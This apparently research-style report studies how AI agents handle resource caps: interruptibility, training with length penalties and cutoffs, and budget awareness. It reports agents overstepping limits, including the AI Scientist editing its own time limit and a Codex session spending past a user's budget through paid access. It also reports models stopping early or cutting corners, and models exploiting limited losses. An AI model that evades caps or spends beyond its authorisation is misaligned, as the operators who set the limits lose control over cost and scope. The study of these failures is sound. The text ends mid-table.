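This work builds on research into safe interruptibility, which means that an agent does not learn to prevent interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa ignore interruptions, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Jan Leike and colleagues later suggested that the difference depends on whether a method learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

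If a hard cap applies throughout training, the agent never continues past it, so training doesn't meet the requirement that every action occur in every state. The proof for Q-learning therefore doesn't establish how the agent will value continuing.

How designers record an intervention can also change the result. If they record the action that the agent selected and treat the intervention as part of the world's response, Q-learning takes the intervention into account and would learn to avoid the whisky. Q-learning could likewise learn to avoid a cutoff if the training data record it as something the world does when the budget runs out, so enforcing a cap from outside does not by itself prevent an agent from learning to resist the cap.

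Any extension of these results to language models is an inference. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that led to high reward. Langlois and Everitt tested a simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, only in an appendix. The agent chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an outside mechanism favoured the actions that the agent's policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to select the worst action most often and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always selected the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two actions and earned −0.54. It behaved differently from every other method, and Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

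Unlike that mechanism, a token cap ends the run without replacing any of the model's words, and the reward depends on how the shortened run turned out. Policy-gradient training would therefore probably treat the cap as part of the environment and favour whatever earned the most reward under it. As with meter tampering, training would reinforce attempts to loosen the cap only if the model sometimes succeeded and scored better as a result. Otherwise, the finished model's behaviour would depend on what else it had learned.

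### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Another reply to the argument is to change the agent's preferences about when it stops, while still assuming that it plans well and knows about its cap. One proposal for keeping agents willing to shut down is to train them to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good nine-unit run to a bad one, but has no preference between any nine-unit run and any 20-unit run, even if someone makes the longer run better.

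The proposal adds the condition that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. Competent agents should meet this condition anyway. It follows that the agent will not give anything up to make a longer run more likely.

Suppose the stakes in the running example are 100, and the agent expects a 90% chance that its run will end at nine units and a 10% chance that it will end at 20. By diverting one unit from the task to loosening its cap, the agent can swap these probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser makes the swap because it raises the task's expected value from 90.5 to 94.4. The agent with no preference about length compares its options separately for each length. If the run ends at nine units, leaving the cap alone is worth 90 and loosening it is worth 88.9. If the run ends at 20, the values are 95.2 and 95. The agent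 leaves the cap alone because that is better at both lengths.

This works only if the agent has to give something up to loosen the cap. If doing the task also loosened the cap, the agent might loosen it by accident. The proposal also suits caps that end a run better than caps that leave the agent working with less. An agent that runs out of money but can keep working has not stopped, so indifference about when it stops would not remove its reason to get more money.

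Indifference to run length can also make an agent careless, because it acts as though it cannot affect when its run will end. If length is measured in hours and the cap is on tokens, the agent has no reason to save tokens to work for longer, and it might use up its whole budget in the first hour. Early tests of the training method used simple reinforcement learning agents, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent managing a real budget.

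### Two recorded cases

In 2024 the company Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code for them and draft papers about the results. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, presents this as an example of an AI seeking resources because they help with its goal.

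A commenter on the post examined Sakana AI's released code and disagreed. The time limit appeared to be in the experiment file that the system was told to edit. The released prompts did not distinguish the limit from the rest of the file and contained no instruction to leave it alone. The commenter could not rule out that an earlier, unreleased version contained such an instruction. Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who lengthens a timeout to make a failing test pass without understanding what the test is for.

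If the commenter is right about the file, the limit was not a hard cap, because it was part of the material the system was supposed to change. The case still partly fits the argument, because the limit got in the way of the task, loosening it was easy, and nothing in the instructions gave the system a reason not to. But the case is not evidence that the system would have tried to defeat a cutoff outside its own work.

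*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a 2026 forum post, describes a case with a real cutoff. A user split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and told them to keep working until it was done. One session used up its subscription quota, and the work then continued through paid access available in its working environment. This added about $453 in charges in one day. The user had set a monthly spending limit of $600, but the month's bill came to $812.47.

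All four premises seem to have been true. The quota ran out before the work was finished, and the instructions ruled out one service but did not mention paid access. An alternative was available, and the user paid for it. The session did not exceed the quota, because it used a different resource that the quota did not cover. The user had expected the $600 limit to stop further spending, but it worked like an advisory budget.

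A commenter called the problem a governance gap, because access to a paid account had effectively served as permission to spend money. The user reported that another coding agent, Claude Code, had always asked before spending anything. If so, the difference might come from how the companies trained their agents or from how the products handle payments. The user's account is detailed, but it covers only one of the ten sessions, and people are more likely to write about an unexpected bill than about an agent that stopped when its quota ran out.

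## How work degrades as a limit approaches

When a limit stops an agent, the operator has only what the agent has finished by then. Graceful degradation means the work loses value gradually as resources run short and leaves usable partial results. Some tasks allow this much more easily than others.

### Summarising files and moving a database

Suppose an agent has to summarise 20 files. Each summary takes one unit of a resource and is worth 5, so the whole job is worth 100. A hard cap of 12 units stops the agent after 12 summaries, which are worth 60. Lowering the cap to 11 loses one more summary.

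The agent can still lose this advantage. If it reads all the files first, at 0.6 units each, it reaches the cap of 12 before writing any summaries. An agent that knows about the cap can start with the most important files and finish each summary before opening the next file.

Moving a database to a new server also takes 20 units and is worth 100, but only once it is complete. If the agent stops partway, the old database is offline and the new one lacks some of its records. That outcome is worth −50. With a cap of 12 units, an agent that knows both the cap and the length of the job doesn't start, and scores 0. An agent that doesn't know about the cap, or expects the move to take only 10 units, starts anyway and scores −50.

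A resource penalty never interrupts a move that takes as long as expected. The agent completes it if the rate is below 5 per unit and never starts it if the rate is above 5. But the agent may abandon the move if it turns out to be longer than expected. Suppose the rate is 4 and the agent learns after ten units that it needs 30 more. Finishing is then worth 100 − 120 = −20, and stopping is worth −50 because of the damage from a half-moved database, so the agent finishes. If the designer forgot to include that damage in the agent's objective, stopping is worth 0, so the agent stops and leaves the database offline.

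With 20 equally valuable files, a penalty also leads the agent to write all of the summaries or none. If the files differ in value, the number of summaries falls gradually as the penalty rate rises. Suppose the most important summary is worth 10, the next 9.5, and so on down to 0.5. At a rate of 5, the agent writes the ten summaries worth more than 5. At a rate of 6, it writes eight.

### Leaving by the nearest exit

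Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known example of an agent that gives up because the penalty for continuing is too high. The agent moves around a grid four columns wide and three rows high, with one blocked square. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is. Every move, including the one into an exit, carries the same penalty.

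When moves are cheap, the agent takes the long way round to avoid slipping into the bad exit. When they are expensive enough, it walks into the bad exit on purpose. How expensive depends on where it is:

| Agent's position | Moves to the +1 exit | Moves to the −1 exit | Cost per move above which it chooses the −1 exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-right corner, below the −1 exit | 4 | 1 | 0.4526 |
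| Left of the −1 exit | 2 | 1 | 1.6497 |

A simpler version without slips shows where these thresholds come from. From the square to the left of the bad exit, taking the bad exit scores −1 − c, where c is the penalty per move, and going to the good exit scores 1 − 2c, so the bad exit is better when c is above 2. From the corner, the scores are −1 − c and 1 − 4c, so the threshold is 2/3. Slips lower both thresholds because they make the longer route take more moves than planned.

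An agent with a cap on its moves and no cost per move would never choose the bad exit, because running out of moves scores 0 and the exit scores −1. But if the designer penalizes hitting the cap with a score of −2, an agent to the left of the bad exit with one move remaining will step into it.

Language-model agents can learn to give up in a similar way. In *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a router, a small model that decides at each step whether an agent should use a cheap or an expensive language model. Training rewarded success and penalized cost. With ordinary reinforcement learning, if every attempt in a batch fails, the cheapest failure gets the highest score, so training can push the router towards always using the cheap model. Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for solving tasks that the cheap model could not solve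 reliably. When they removed the bonus, the router saved money instead of paying for the reasoning that difficult tasks needed.

They then ran routers trained with a penalty under hard caps of 5, 10 or 15 expensive calls per task. After the last expensive call, the agent carried on with the cheap model. These are the results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks:

| Cap on expensive calls | Success after training with a small penalty | Share of cap used | Success after training with a large penalty | Share of cap used |
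|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0% | 99% | 54.2% | 96% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 98% | 56.6% | 75% |
| 15 | 60.0% | 92% | 55.5% | 55% |

The agent succeeded 40.0% of the time with the cheap model alone and 63.5% with the expensive model alone, which took about 20 calls per task. Even under the tightest cap, the agent therefore kept some of the expensive model's benefit. But the router trained with a small penalty used its calls too freely under the tight cap, and the one trained with a large penalty left almost half its calls unused under the loose cap. Both routers' prompts included the remaining budget, but neither router had trained with a cap, and they did not adjust enough.

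### Agents that can go broke

A cap can also change which risks an agent takes before it runs out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose rewards are also the resource that keeps them running, as profits are for a company. They build on an existing model called the survival bandit. The agent starts with a budget b, and each action has an uncertain reward R, which the agent adds to its budget. A negative reward reduces the budget, and when the budget reaches zero the run ends. Because the agent cannot lose more than it has, the reward it actually receives is

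max(−b, R)

In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves when total satisfaction reaches zero. The assistant can give three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with 10 points and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

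When the assistant has plenty of satisfaction left, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average. With only 10 points and one round left, it gives the very detailed answer. A loss of 100 would then take away only 10 points, the same as a loss of 20, so only the probability of each loss matters.

If many rounds remain, an assistant that runs out also loses everything it could have earned later, which discourages gambling. An assistant with little satisfaction in reserve then keeps asking for more detail until it has enough in reserve to risk a proper answer. The same low budget can make an agent reckless near the end of its task and timid near the beginning. In this example, an assistant on a low budget still gambles with 100 rounds left, but not with 200.

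The agent's interests diverge from those of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, when the principal has to bear the whole loss. Another example shows this with two coins. Flipping the silver coin always earns $1, and flipping the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The player starts with $1, has three flips, and must stop if the money runs out. A player who cannot lose more than the current balance does best by starting with gold, which gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver.

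Now suppose the principal has to pay the full $10 whenever the gold coin loses. Gold then earns nothing on average. The player's best strategy is to flip silver only after two wins with gold, which happens in a quarter of games, so the principal earns $0.25 on average. Flipping silver three times would have earned $3.

Raising the nominal penalty for the worst outcome does not help. An assistant with 10 points would lose only 10 even if the very detailed answer could incur a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 100. The principal can instead raise the reward for a safer outcome. Adding more than 8 points to the reward for a neutral reaction would make the assistant ask for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee this effect only when the safe and harmful actions share no outcomes, because a bonus on a shared outcome encourages both actions.

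Five language models also played the coin game. With ten rounds, all five started with silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) started with gold if the prompt let them think for as long as they needed, and with silver if it told them to think as little as possible. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. This demonstration used a handful of prompts, each of which told the model to maximise its expected returns. It shows that these models could work out the advantage of limited losses, but not that they would exploit it in an ordinary job.

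A token cap fits this model only loosely, since an agent can't win tokens back. But the agent's losses are still limited when the cap lets its last action finish. The platform Avilla describes checks spending between requests, so an agent with one cent left could start a one-dollar request, and the operator would pay the difference.

### Whether agents know how much they have left

An agent can only pace itself if it has budget awareness, which is the ability to track what it has left, predict what it needs and plan accordingly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answered questions by running web searches and opening pages, with the same cap on each tool. An agent stopped when it gave an answer or used up either allowance. They also built a Budget Tracker, which told the agent after every tool call how many calls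 it had used and how many remained. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose answers are hard to find:

| Cap on each tool | Budget Tracker | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
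| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, and only 0.8% of questions needed a cap above 50. Accuracy rose by about two points, but results at a cap of 100 varied by 1.2 points between repeated runs, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

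With the tracker and a cap of ten, the agent did as well as it had with a cap of 100 and no tracker, and cost about a third less. It ran slightly more searches than the agent with a cap of ten and no tracker, but opened almost twice as many pages. At a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points for all three models on all three sets of questions.

These gains may not come entirely from knowing the budget. The tracker also included advice on how to use tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of what remained. The small coding agent that Nabi and colleagues tested mostly ignored a cap stated in its prompt. A running count may work better than stating the cap once at the start, but the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the difference in results could have another cause.

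An agent can count what it has used more easily than it can predict how much more a task needs. Lin and colleagues tested prediction by letting agents finish tasks without a budget, then replaying each run and asking the same agent after every turn how much more it would use. The agent could give a range or declare the task impossible. The study covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, research questions, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

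Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at predicting their own resource use. On the research questions, Opus succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but its predicted ranges contained the actual remaining use only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges were right 36.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness. They apply this figure to the accuracy of the ranges in one place and to predictions of success in another, so it is safer to treat the correlation as weak than to rely on the exact number.

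For every model on every kind of task, agents more often underestimated than overestimated how much more they would use. In runs that eventually failed, agents still predicted success more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run, when an agent may have too little budget left to make use of the warning.

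Stopping each run the first time the agent called its task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some runs succeeded after the agent had called the task impossible. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2, which also raised the most false alarms. These figures don't subtract the tokens used to ask for the predictions. On the research questions, the savings were close to zero because most runs were too short to benefit.

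Training can improve these predictions, though unevenly. Fine-tuning raised a small model's (Qwen2.5-7B) accuracy at judging whether it could finish the box-pushing puzzles from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further reinforcement learning, its predicted ranges for the resources it still needed contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

### Runs that end with nothing to show

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) reported results in October 2026 for ten models working under strict caps on three tasks: extracting product details from shop listings, judging whether products matched a shopper's search, and detecting text written by AI. Each task had between 2.6 and 5.6 million items. An agent had ten hours and 5 million tokens, weighted by type, to label every item and save the answers in one file. This budget was too small to send each item to a language model,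 so the agent had to build something that used fewer resources, such as a program or a small trained model. It could check its remaining budget at any time, and it was told that the software would end the run if the agent reached either limit.

Each model ran each task twice, for a total of 60 runs. The software stopped 21 of them at the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included the phrase "keeping an eye on the budget". The model then started a script that sent thousands of items to a language model one after another, and soon ran out of tokens.

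In principle, this work divides as easily as summarising files, because a complete file of rough answers would have earned some credit. An agent could have used a simple program to write that file early, then replaced it whenever it had better answers. The failed agents instead arranged the work so that everything depended on a last step they never reached.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but no cutoff. Some scores rose substantially. Opus 5's average for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the shop listings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled, from 0.184 to 0.386. But on matching products to searches, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only about half the score it gets when it judges items one at a time.

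Of the 60 runs, 48 originally scored clearly below what the same model achieved one item at a time. Substituting the repeated runs for the originals lowered that number to 47. So the cutoff did great damage in a few cases, but most of the shortfall had other causes. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because the repeated runs replaced ones that had gone badly, and a second attempt at those would probably have scored better on average even with the cutoff in place.

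In the other 39 runs, the agent decided that it had finished, sometimes much too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened the input file, saw the first 49 lines and missed a notice that there were more. It delivered 49 answers and ended the run with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

### Wrapping up too early

A false belief that a limit is close can also lead an agent to stop too soon. Language models have a context window, the amount of text they can handle at once, and a long job can fill it. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that as its window filled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and decided more quickly to finish. Cognition's researchers called this "context anxiety" and saw the model cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space (Fortune, 2025).

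fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry* reports that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave precise but incorrect figures. Cognition's remedy included turning on a much larger window of a million tokens. Lin and colleagues instead measured optimism in their agents, which underestimated how much they still needed rather than how much they had left.

Cognition's report comes from everyday use of one model, without a controlled comparison, so it cannot show how often the model cut corners or how much quality suffered. However, Anthropic described the same tendency in its 2025 prompting advice, saying that Claude might try to wrap up work as it approached the context limit. For systems that compress old text automatically, Anthropic suggested telling the model not to stop early and to save its progress before the context window refreshed.

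Newer models may have less of this problem. Cognition's head of research called Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight, though the quote comes from an Anthropic customer story, *Working at the frontier* (2026), which is not a neutral source. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still gives model-specific guidance on finishing long tasks for Claude Fable 5.2 and on early stopping in long agent prompts for Claude Haiku 5.5.

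An advisory budget can have a similar effect. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation for task budgets warned that Claude might respond to a clearly insufficient budget by declining the task, cutting its scope sharply or stopping early with a partial result. Its example was a budget of 20,000 tokens, the feature's minimum, for a coding job of several hours. Declining is the right response when the budget is too small for a database move, but with a stack of files it means losing the work that could have been done within the budget.

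The same documentation described how an operator could accidentally make Claude stop early. If the operator's software resends the whole conversation with each request and also reduces the stated budget, the countdown falls too fast. Claude then wraps up while it still has tokens left, which can spoil the work.

### Warnings, reserves and checkpoints

Operators can soften a cap by warning the agent before it reaches the limit. Anthropic recommends combining its advisory budget with an enforced limit on output. To choose the advisory budget, the operator runs a sample of tasks without one and records how much each uses. Anthropic suggests starting at the 99th percentile, which covers all tasks except the 1% that use the most. A budget at that level would rarely constrain ordinary work, and the operator can then try lower ones.

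A warning is more useful if the agent has enough budget left to act on it, so some systems keep a reserve for winding down. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation for a program that manages coding agents, describes a default mode in which the agent gets one final turn to save its work and write a summary once 20% or less of its budget remains. In an alternative mode, the program waits until nothing is left and then suggests a downgrade. The default mode is triggered by the remaining budget, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is in trouble, which agents tend to do late.

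A reserve also prevents some runs from finishing. Suppose that moving the database takes anywhere from 12 to 28 units, with every length equally likely, that the cap is 24, and that restoring the old database takes four units. Without a reserve, the agent finishes in 75% of runs and leaves the database half-moved in 25%. With a reserve of four units, the agent stops at 20 if it has not finished and restores the old database. It finishes in only 50% of runs but never leaves the database half-moved.

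| Value of a half-moved database | Expected value without a reserve | Expected value with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| −100 | 50 | 50 |
| −200 | 25 | 50 |

In this example, the reserve is worthwhile only if a half-moved database does more harm than a complete move does good. An agent with better budget awareness wouldn't face this dilemma. If it could tell after 20 units whether four more would be enough, it would finish the move when it could and restore the old database when it couldn't, and its expected value would be 75 in all three rows.

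Checkpoints, saved states from which work can resume, also reduce the loss. The agent in Avilla's example could resume its market report because the platform had kept its files, the state of its tools and its conversation. For an agent summarising files or gathering sources, a cap that pauses the work in this way does little more than delay it.

A checkpoint saves the state of the agent's work but not the state of the world. If the agent pauses while moving a database, customers cannot use the database until somebody raises the cap. The operator can avoid this by planning the move so that the old database keeps running while the agent copies the records, with a quick switch to the new one at the end. If a cap then stops the agent before the switch, the resources already used are wasted, but customers still have a working database.

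## Training experiments with length penalties and length cutoffs

An agent that handles a limit badly may do better after training under one. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, often eight or 16. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of these experiments, then calculates

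advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

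This reward does not discourage length, and models trained on it can write thousands of tokens about elementary arithmetic. Designers add a limit in one of two ways:

- Length penalty: in the form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives, a right answer of L tokens earns 1 − γ·L, where γ is a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer earns 0.
- Length cutoff: in the form that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses, an answer earns 1 if it is right and has no more than τ tokens, and 0 otherwise.

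Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model writes two correct answers, one of 2,000 tokens and one of 6,000. A penalty of 0.0001 per token reduces their rewards to 0.8 and 0.4. A cutoff at 4,000 tokens instead leaves the shorter answer's reward at 1 and reduces the longer answer's to 0.

### A cutoff in training acts as a step-shaped penalty

Training software usually enforces a length cutoff by truncation, which means stopping the model in the middle of its answer. Truncation is a hard cap during training, but the model learns only through the reward. A designer could produce the same rewards by letting every answer finish and then subtracting 1 from the reward for correct answers that were too long. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes truncation and length penalties as cases of one formula, in which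 truncation is a step-shaped penalty.

Length penalties and cutoffs still differ in what the model can learn from. A cutoff removes everything the model would have written past it, so training cannot directly discourage any of that text. The cutoff also no longer applies after training, and Lamb and colleagues warn that staying within budget under a cutoff is not evidence that a model has learned to stop without one.

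### Where a per-token penalty stops the reasoning

*Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains why a fixed penalty per token can reduce accuracy. Let A(L) be the model's accuracy when it writes L tokens. Accuracy rises with length up to a length L* and then levels off. As in the running example, a model with a fixed penalty earns the most reward where the slope of A equals the penalty rate, λ. The slope is positive below L* and zero beyond it, so any positive penalty rate leads the model to stop before its accuracy peaks. For example, if another 1,000 tokens would raise accuracy by one percentage point (0.01), a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens outweighs the gain.

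Liu, Cao and colleagues propose rewarding longer reasoning early in training, then switching to a growing penalty once accuracy stops improving. The slope condition still applies at the end of training, so any benefit must come from what the model learned earlier or from a lower final penalty rate. They argue that the schedule never does worse than a fixed penalty, but they score the lengths from both methods at the schedule's final rate, where the schedule's length is best by definition, so the argument does not establish a benefit.

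*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with several length penalties at different strengths on three models. Accuracy rose with average length and then fell, contrary to the assumption that it levels off. Past the peak, the model's most common answer to a question continued to improve, but individual answers varied more, so any single answer was more likely to be wrong. A moderate penalty can therefore raise accuracy if a model writes too much. The best strength differed between methods and models, so a designer has to search for it.

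A uniform penalty also doesn't distinguish useful tokens from useless ones. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the length of the whole response shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 3.9 points. Concentrating the penalty on less important steps preserved accuracy better. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that recommends search queries. A short output might mean the user's intention was obvious, or it might mean the model had guessed a popular query without looking at the user's data. Under a fixed penalty, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to make good recommendations without reasoning.

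### An 8,192-token cutoff

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested plain truncation on a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on about 40,000 competition problems and treated any answer that exceeded the cutoff as wrong. These are the results on four sets of test problems, with separate figures for the hardest set, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Cutoff in training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy |
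|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

The 8,192-token cutoff reduced length by 71% and average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but AIME accuracy fell by 4.1 points. More than three quarters of AIME answers exceeded the cutoff, compared with 15% on the easier MATH-500. The 4.1-point drop is little more than one of the exam's 30 problems, but AIME accuracy fell further with each tighter cutoff, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model lost only 1.2 points on AIME under the same cutoff.

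Truncation gives a long right answer the same reward as a wrong one. To avoid this, Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed LASER, which keeps the full reward for any right answer and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer is shorter than a target length. LASER allows 16,384 tokens in training, so it rarely cuts off an answer, and a right answer that exceeds the target loses only the bonus. With a target of 2,048 tokens, the small model averaged 2,895 tokens, almost the same as with the 8,192-token cutoff, but without the cutoff's loss in accuracy. Its accuracy was 57.1% on average and 29.2% on AIME.

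A version with longer targets for harder questions did even better. It rated each question easy, medium or hard by how often the model's current answers were right. Its best configuration reached 60.3% average accuracy with 3,520 tokens.

### DLER and the training algorithm

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used plain truncation at 4,000 tokens, a tighter cutoff than the one that had hurt AIME results. They attributed the loss of accuracy to three problems in the training algorithm and argued that earlier work had blamed the wrong component.

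Cutting answers off at a length limit gives many of them a reward of zero, which makes rewards vary more within each group of answers to the same question. GRPO calculates advantages by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but an estimate from only 16 answers is noisy, and this biases the advantages. DLER instead divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of questions. This raised AIME accuracy by about three points over GRPO, with answers of roughly the same length.

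The model explored too little and settled early on a narrow range of answers. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it ignores tokens that hit the limit. Only about 1% of tokens reached it, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. DLER raises the upper limit so that the model can learn from them.

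At the start of training, all 16 answers to a question earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mainly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right on about 40% of questions. These were mostly easy, and they pulled the model towards very short answers. It settled at about 2,000 tokens, although it could use 4,000. DLER discards questions on which all 16 rewards are the same, since they leave nothing to compare, and draws others. With this change, the model shortened its answers quickly at first, then gradually lengthened them again to use more of its allowance.

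With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used far fewer tokens without losing accuracy:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |
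| Average length | | | 7,747 | 2,405 |

The model wrote short answers even though the tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens. In separate tests with tighter cutoffs, the DLER models' advantage over other models trained to give shorter answers was greater at 4,000 tokens than at 5,000.

These figures compare the trained model with one that received no further training, so they don't show that the cutoff itself was harmless. Extra practice on mathematics may have offset a loss of accuracy from the cutoff. The recipe worked less well on a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. A cutoff of 6,000 tokens reduced its average length from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attributed the loss to the public training problems, which may be too easy for a model of that ability. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest changes from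 training, scaled down, to the original model. This raised the average length to 3,237 tokens.

The DLER paper then tested its recipe with other length rewards, including LASER's bonus and a reward that varied smoothly with the distance from a target length. Each did better with the recipe than without it, but none produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the rest. Changing the reward moved the model along a single trade-off curve between length and accuracy. Plain truncation remained competitive and took the least compute to train with, because it stopped long answers early.

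If that result holds more widely, the choice between a penalty and a cutoff in training matters less than how well the algorithm learns from either. But the test covered only one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems.

### When truncation fails

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) had much worse results with truncation in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*. Their own method penalises length only on questions the model has mastered, meaning all eight of its current answers are right. Answers up to the median length of those eight carry no penalty. Above the median, the penalty rises steadily to 1 for the longest answer.

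One experiment compared a gradual length penalty with cutting off answers to mastered questions at a target length. The cutoff made training unstable. The model's answers grew longer on average, many contained meaningless repetition, and accuracy collapsed. With the gradual penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 18.8% with a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy, and by 37.5% with a loss of 2.7 points.

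Unlike DLER, Li and colleagues' experiment kept questions on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, and its cutoff changed with the model's recent answers instead of staying at a fixed length. Either difference could explain the instability, so the result does not directly contradict DLER. Together, the two experiments suggest that truncation works well only with a suitable algorithm, and that a gradual penalty may depend less on the choice of algorithm.

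Restricting the penalty to questions the model has mastered also avoids rewarding quick failures on hard ones. A reward for quick failures can push a router towards always using the cheap model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a more gradual method that penalizes length more heavily on questions the model usually gets right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sometimes rewards length instead. For each question, it compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the model's answers with that of the longer half, then encourages shorter or longer answers, whichever were more accurate.

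After training on mathematics alone, Li and colleagues' model also wrote 31.8% shorter answers to programming problems. Its score on them rose by 3.7 points because programs that had previously been too long for the test's own cutoff now fitted within it.

### Adaptive penalty rates

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a learned multiplier to penalize only the part of an answer that exceeded the length budget.

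The penalty rate also has a ceiling, so that a correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and the longest possible answer is 4,000, the ceiling is 1, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens still scores at least 0.

They compared the method with several others on DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
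|---|---|---|
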